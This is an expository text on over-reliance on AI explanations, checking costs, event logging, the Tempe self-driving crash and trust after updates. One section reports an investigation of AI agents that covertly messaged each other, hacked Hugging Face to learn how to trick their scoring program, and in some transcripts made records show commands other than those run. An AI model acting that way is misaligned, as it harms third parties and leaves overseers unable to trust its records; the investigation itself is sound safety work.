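The third experiment asked 1,000 people to estimate all the prices before they learned about the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms, and that guessing the model's prediction had pulled their own estimates towards it. In the fourth experiment, 800 people did not guess the model's prediction. Those who saw the formula still did worse, so guessing could not have been the only cause. But when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination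 of bedrooms and bathrooms, people made larger corrections and the disadvantage essentially disappeared.

The formula was simple and described the model accurately, but it didn't help people find the error. Somebody who knows that each bathroom adds $350,000 to the predicted price can reproduce the model's mistake exactly without asking whether a third bathroom is worth that much in a one-bedroom flat. Asking people to predict a robot's actions is therefore a good test for visitors who have to share a corridor with it, but technicians who have to overrule it also need to be tested on cases where the robot is wrong.

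### Whether people and the system do better together

Many earlier studies found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues reviewed a group of these and found that the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In one study, people working alone correctly classified 51.1% of reviews as fake or genuine, people with the AI's help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. When the AI is more accurate than the people using it, anything that persuades them to accept more of its answers will raise their score.

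For example, suppose the technicians distrust the robot and accept only 50 of its 80 right proposals and 10 of its 20 wrong ones. Their joint score is 50 right proposals accepted plus 10 wrong ones rejected, or 60. If the robot adds the message "I have checked this carefully" and they now accept 75 right proposals and 17 wrong ones, the score rises to 75 + 3 = 78, even though the message gives no information about any particular trip.

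To rule this out, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. In their studies, 1,626 people either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered the law school questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. On the reviews, people could earn a bonus for scoring above 90%, which gave them a reason not to follow the AI blindly.

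On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. For beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI 84%, and the two together 89%. When people also saw highlights on the words that influenced the AI, the score was 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations did not significantly improve the overall score on the other tasks either. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they lowered accuracy on beer reviews and law questions.

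The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy hardly changed. To be more accurate, a person who doubts the AI's answer also has to find a better one.

Explanations do not always increase over-reliance. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* describes personnel selection experiments in which, without time pressure, heatmaps increased reliance only on correct advice, but did not improve people's overall performance. Measuring only over-reliance would have missed this effect, and measuring only acceptance of correct advice would have overstated the benefit.

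*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations did worse on decisions than on creating content, such as writing. Working together tended to improve performance when people alone were better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI alone was better. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference.

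These experiments used systems that are now old, but better systems may make the problem worse. As systems improve, the AI will do better alone on more tasks, and a person who overrules it on those tasks will usually be wrong. The average covers many designs and tasks, so it does not show that every explanation is useless.

### What checking costs

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check an AI by weighing the effort against what they gain, and that they have no reason to use an explanation that takes as much effort to check as the original problem. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted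 its path, which went through a wall when its answer was wrong.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced over-reliance and made people's answers more accurate. When the AI gave the same path in words ("left, up, right"), people in both the 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 mazes over-relied more than with highlights, and about as much as with no explanation.

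An example with invented numbers shows why this pattern makes sense. Suppose a wrong answer is as bad for a person as losing 5 minutes' work, and the AI is wrong one time in five. By the rule used for the secretary's £500 booking, the person should check an answer only if checking takes less than 0.2 × 5 = 1 minute.

| | Time to check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze, no explanation | 20 seconds | Yes |
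| Small maze, highlighted path | 10 seconds | Yes |
| Large maze, no explanation | 4 minutes | No |
| Large maze, path in words | 3 minutes | No |
| Large maze, highlighted path | 45 seconds | Yes |

The highlighted path changes the user's decision only in the large maze. A larger reward for a right answer should also make people check more. In the fourth study, with 114 people, participants over-relied less when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

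In another study, the AI's path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to 0%, but only 15 people saw this version. The color change also came close to revealing that the answer was wrong, and a real system could mark its mistakes this way only if it could detect them.

The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations because the path showed whether the answer was right. A path that reached an exit without crossing a wall proved that the exit was right, and every wrong answer came with a path that visibly broke the rules. Highlighted words in a beer review don't show whether the AI is right, because most reviews contain both praise and criticism. An AI that wrongly calls a review positive can still highlight real words of praise, so a person has to read the rest of the review to find the mistake, as she would have done without the AI.

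The book-review task in the study by Bansal and colleagues weakly supports this account. When the AI was wrong about a book review, explaining its answer raised people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. On the other two tasks, explanations lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. People found most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews easy to spot, and the researchers suggest that people may have learned to rely on the AI less after seeing some obvious errors.

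### Making people think first

A designer can make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, instead of making the answer easier to check. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace.

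Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a note of its confidence. The others used one of three designs meant to make them think. They had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove. It pools the three designs because their results did not differ significantly.

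| | No AI | Explanation at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first clearly reduced over-reliance, but their total score hardly changed. A quarter of the questions had wrong suggestions, so these figures imply that accuracy on the other questions fell from about 72% to 67%. People became more willing to reject the AI's good advice as well as its bad advice. Both groups also scored well below the AI's own 75%. When the AI was wrong, people made to think first still did much worse than people who never saw its suggestion.

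The designs also helped some people more than others. On questions where the AI was wrong, the share of answers that identified both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. A hospital that tests such a design only on technicians who enjoy demanding mental work may overestimate the benefit.

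These designs would make the most sense where accepting a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a correct one. For example, a pharmacist could write down a dose before seeing the system's suggestion. For routine deliveries, the delay would probably outweigh the benefit.

### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

Answers from language models are harder to check than a path through a maze, because the explanation is usually more text from the same model. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues that separated the effects of explanations, sources and inconsistencies. Explanations generally increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Verifiable sources reduced over-reliance on incorrect answers and supported reliance on correct ones. People also took inconsistencies in an answer as a sign that it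 was unreliable.

The effort of checking is a plausible explanation. If a chatbot writes that a clinic opens at nine and then recommends arriving at half past eight to be seen immediately, the reader can notice the problem without outside knowledge. A link to the clinic's opening hours is also quick to check. An explanation that the clinic opens early "to serve working patients" gives her nothing to check. A developer who trains a model to write more consistently may remove a useful warning sign if the model doesn't also become more accurate.

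People often don't open sources. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that got half of them wrong. Participants could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked everything because they thought the questions were too hard for a chatbot, while others never checked. Whether people checked depended mainly on what they already believed about chatbots, not on the particular answer.

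A friendlier chatbot made people agree more with its wrong answers. People who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search did not. Participants chose how to check, so this doesn't show that the second AI helped them. The chatbot was also wrong far more often than people would normally expect, so people may rely on chatbots at different rates in everyday use.

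Even detailed evidence may change people's opinion of a system without changing how they work. PaperTrail divides a language model's answer into claims, matches each with evidence from scientific papers, and marks unsupported claims and findings that the answer omits. Twenty-six researchers edited text written by a language model, using PaperTrail and, for comparison, an ordinary display with citations. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail but did not edit its text more. The added detail cluttered the screen, and the researchers were short of time.

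Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the text people changed. This is a rough measure, because a person can correct a wrong number while barely changing the text, or rewrite every sentence and leave the number wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, measured reliance more directly. They planted errors in a chatbot's answers and checked whether these ended up in the final work of 77 people, who solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip.

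People who over-relied on the chatbot tended to skip careful reading of the task, copy whole passages and keep returning to its answers. Some hesitated over an error and asked a follow-up question, but still accepted the error. People who relied less on the chatbot read the task closely at the start and edited what they pasted. Software could use these patterns to decide when to suggest that users check an answer. But copying a passage is sensible when the passage is right, so developers would first need to measure how often the suggestion was unnecessary.

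### When an explanation exposes an error

An explanation can reduce over-reliance if it usually shows a visible mistake when the output is wrong, and if spotting that mistake takes less effort than solving the problem. For example, a nurse standing beside an open door can easily see the mistake in "The camera classified the door as closed at 14:02." The robot could say "I chose the safest route" about any route, so that explanation meets neither condition.

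People also have to look in the right place. In the experiments with flats, the number of bathrooms was on the screen and would have taken a second to check, but people apparently failed to notice it, so the effort of checking alone cannot explain their mistakes. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, argue that research on over-reliance has concentrated on behaviour and tools and neglected how people work an AI's output into their own thinking. This is a fair criticism of tests that report only how often people accepted an answer. Asking participants afterwards what they looked at and why they accepted a wrong output would help distinguish those who saw no reason to check from those who checked and missed the error.

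Buçinca and colleagues favour a different account from Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence. The two accounts could both be right if people rely on that impression when checking takes too much effort. That would explain why explanations helped in large mazes but mostly made people more likely to agree with the AI on the law questions, where testing an argument can take as much thought as answering the question.

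Before running a full test, developers can try out an explanation on a few people. They could give them 20 wrong outputs and 20 right ones, half of each with the explanation, and ask them to find the errors as quickly as possible. The developers should count false alarms as well as errors found. If the explanation doesn't let people find more errors or find them faster, it is unlikely to help anyone who is busy with other work.

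An explanation that passes still needs the full test, because people told to look for errors will look harder than people on an ordinary shift. Faster checking can also come with false confidence. With a checklist, users of a web agent found errors faster but were more confident when they missed one. Most participants in these experiments were strangers working online for small payments, so the hospital should run the final test with its own technicians, on trips from its own corridors. It should leave out any explanation that makes the technicians accept more of the robot's mistakes, unless there is a larger gain elsewhere.

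## Recording behaviour, investigating failures and revising trust

Tests can only use known mistakes. A robot in daily use will make others, and the hospital can learn from them only if the robot recorded what led up to them.

### What a log needs to contain

Suppose a robot carrying a blood sample turns back at an open door. To reconstruct the decision, an engineer needs a time-stamped record of each processing stage from the camera to the wheels.

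| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The camera image, the laser readings and the nurse's request |
| Estimate of the state | "Door 12 closed, confidence 0.71", and the labels the door had before that |
| Options considered | Through the door: impossible. Detour: 150 seconds. |
| Chosen plan | Detour by the ramp |
| Actions | The speed the planner ordered for each wheel, and the speed it reached |
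| Software version | The versions of the planner and the door classifier, and which data trained the classifier |
| Human interventions | The technician's override at 14:03, and what her screen displayed at the time |

Without the second row, the engineer could see that the door was open and that the robot turned round, but not whether the classifier or the planner failed. A learned policy has no list of options, so its log should record the probability of each action. For a language-model agent, the log should include the agent's instructions, every tool call and reply, and the full reasoning trace.

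Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard. The draft standard requires data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. According to the draft, a robot would break this rule if it read its own recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?"

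Most of the useful fields in the draft are optional, including those for camera images and for the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. The draft has no dedicated field for the robot's estimate of the state or the options it rejected. The robot's version is also optional and appears in a single record about the whole robot, so it cannot show which software made each decision. Manufacturers can add their own fields, and a buyer should ask for these.

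When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest entries. At ten entries a second, a recorder with room for a million holds about 28 hours. If a nurse waits until Monday to report something that happened on Friday, the evidence will be gone. The robot should therefore save a separate copy of the recording after every collision or override.

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. This requirement was postponed along with other rules for high-risk systems, and now starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes the logs must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. For most systems, the provider has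 to work out which fields serve these purposes. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests giving each dataset and training run an identifier, so that engineers can trace unwanted behaviour back to the data.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and version numbers is not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. A record of what people were doing can matter as much as the machine's data, whether or not Article 12 requires one. It did in the investigation of a death in Arizona.

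### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents to improve safety and does not assign blame, used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

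| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
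| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her, and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The car detected Herzberg early but never predicted that she would cross. The software predicted an object's path from the object's previous positions and a typical goal for that type of object. Whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using the earlier positions.

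If a person is 4.2 metres to the left of the car's path and was 4.9 metres away half a second earlier, she is moving towards it at 1.4 metres per second and will reach it in three seconds. If the software has just relabelled her, it has only the 4.2-metre measurement and cannot calculate her speed. In Tempe, the software treated the pedestrian as stationary after most of the label changes.

Keeping the pedestrian's earlier positions might not have been enough, because the software also assigned her the wrong goals. When it classified her as a "vehicle" or "bicycle" for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the lane like other traffic. The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

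The fault therefore lay largely between perception and planning. Detection at 5.6 seconds might have passed a test of the sensors alone, and the planner might have passed a test in which every object kept its correct label. Engineers can look for such faults by replaying a logged approach, changing only the labels, and checking whether the predicted path jumps.

The late prediction left too little room to brake. The software limited both how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could increase. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car was about 50 metres away at 2.6 seconds and could have stopped in about 42 metres within those limits. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 metres away and needed about 40 metres to stop.

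Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but the software didn't alert her. After the delay, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision. It was not designed to brake hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

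Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### What the operator could and could not know

The operator's tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, but it did not show that the software kept changing how it classified an object ahead. The first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to prevent the crash.

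The operator could have seen Herzberg by watching the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The camera facing her showed that she looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone.

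She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. The conflict between her account and these records shows why Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, recommend combining recorded data with interviews. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, had volunteers practise this by comparing witnesses' accounts of a staged accident with data from the ethical black box.

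The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had recordings that could show when an operator was not watching the road, but it rarely reviewed them.

Even with this detailed record, a communication delay prevented investigators from determining whether the car had begun its gradual slowdown before the operator took the wheel.

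Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed, and to brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is plausible, since the old software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it is the company's own claim about a case its engineers already knew.

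### Investigating hundreds of agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately but had found a way to exchange messages. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

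METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing a single agent's actions and unedited reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other.

Matching messages to the transcripts let the investigators follow how one agent's request changed what others did. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The board started on 8 July, the attack accelerated on 11 July, and activity fell the next day after many of the agents' runs ended.

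The reasoning traces helped explain why. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Traces alone are weak evidence of motive, but the agents' messages and earlier joint projects supported the same explanation.

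The investigators also checked how complete their data was. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. From this they estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Several things remained uncertain:

- Exact times. The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
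- Missing activity. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's work, and some agents had also communicated elsewhere.
- False records. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record show one command while a different one ran. The cases that investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
- Errors in the analysis. The transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents sometimes made mistakes, and one summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack.
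- The cause in training. The investigation did not cover how the agents had learned to behave this way, or whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to answer these last questions too, which could take weeks or months. OpenAI set the dates this investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR said the report identified any important removals. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing.

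A log of tool calls is reliable evidence only if the agent cannot interfere with the software that runs or records them. Even if data can only flow into the recorder, it will store a false entry if the agent alters the data before it arrives. Investigators therefore need a second record from a system the agent does not control. For the surgeon's trip to Amsterdam, this could be the airline's list of bookings.

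### How much a clean record proves

Most of the time, a log will contain successes, and these are evidence too. Suppose a robot completes 300 trips without a failure. If it fails on a fraction p of trips and the trips are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A robot that fails on more than 1% of trips would complete 300 trips without a failure, as this one did, less than one time in twenty. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%, but it has not shown that the rate is zero. After n trips without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so it is about 10% after 30 trips and 0.1% after 3,000. A single failure in 300 trips raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

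The trips also have to be independent. If failures depend on something that affects a whole day, such as a wet floor, then 300 trips over ten days are more like ten observations than 300. Ten days without a failure give an upper bound of 26% on the share of days with a failure.

The trips must also represent future use. Suppose the hospital opens a new wing that will receive a fifth of all deliveries. The old trips contain no direct evidence about deliveries there, so from the record alone the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 21%. An engineer may have good reason to expect a much lower rate, for example because the new corridors have the same doors and lighting as the old ones, but somebody has to check that they do.

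Even very long records can be weak evidence about rare disasters. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If none of those runs had killed anyone, and all had been independent and representative, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would still have been one in about 16,700 runs. On an 11.2-mile route, that is one per 187,000 miles or so, a distance that someone driving 12,000 miles a year would cover in less than 16 years. Uber was also still developing the software, so many of the runs probably used older versions.

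An update weakens the evidence because the record describes the old version's behaviour. The hospital can feed the logged inputs from the 300 trips to the new version and compare its decisions with the old ones. If they all match, much of the evidence still applies to similar trips. If the new version turns left where the old one turned right, the log cannot show what would have happened next, so the hospital needs new trips to find out.

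When a failure occurs, its cause should determine which parts of the system users trust less. If investigators find that the door classifier fails on glass doors, the hospital should stop relying on it near glass but may have little reason to trust the route planner less. After a repair, the count of successful trips past glass doors should start again from zero.

### When a more accurate version causes more mistakes

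An update can also make people's knowledge of the system outdated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year she learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this and may follow its wrong advice.

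The researchers tested the effect in an online game in which people decided whether objects were defective. An AI suggested an answer for each of 150 objects. People earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. At first the AI was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern that people could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Halfway through, an update raised its accuracy to 85%.

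When the update introduced new kinds of mistake, people earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate AI, but they earned more if the updated AI made only some of the old mistakes and no new ones.

For example, suppose a player has learned the old pattern perfectly. Out of 100 objects, she accepts the AI's 80 right answers and earns 320 cents. After the update the AI makes only 15 mistakes, but all of them are on kinds of object where she trusts it. If she doesn't change her habits, she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. If the 15 mistakes had all been on blue squares, she would still have earned 320 cents.

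Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the calculation, the harmful update scores 65/80, or 81%, and the harmless one scores 100%, although both are 85% accurate.

They also trained models on real data about reoffending, loans and deaths in hospital, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000. The models trained on more data performed better, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. Real updates may change a model less, since a developer would rarely start with so few examples.

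Developers can make a new version more compatible with the old one by penalising mistakes during training on cases the old version got right. In these experiments, a moderate penalty often reduced accuracy only slightly, while very high compatibility reduced it more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tested adapting the penalty to individual users. The results varied widely and were sometimes worse.

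The game was much simpler than hospital work, and the players' results stabilised again as they learned the new pattern. But technicians who see a robot fail once a month would take far longer to learn a new pattern than players who got feedback on every object.

Before installing an update, the hospital should ask the manufacturer for the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If these cases have something in common, the hospital can warn the technicians, for example that the robot now misjudges doors beside glass partitions. If they have no clear pattern, a warning will not help much, and the hospital may do better to keep the old version or supervise the new one closely until it has its own record.
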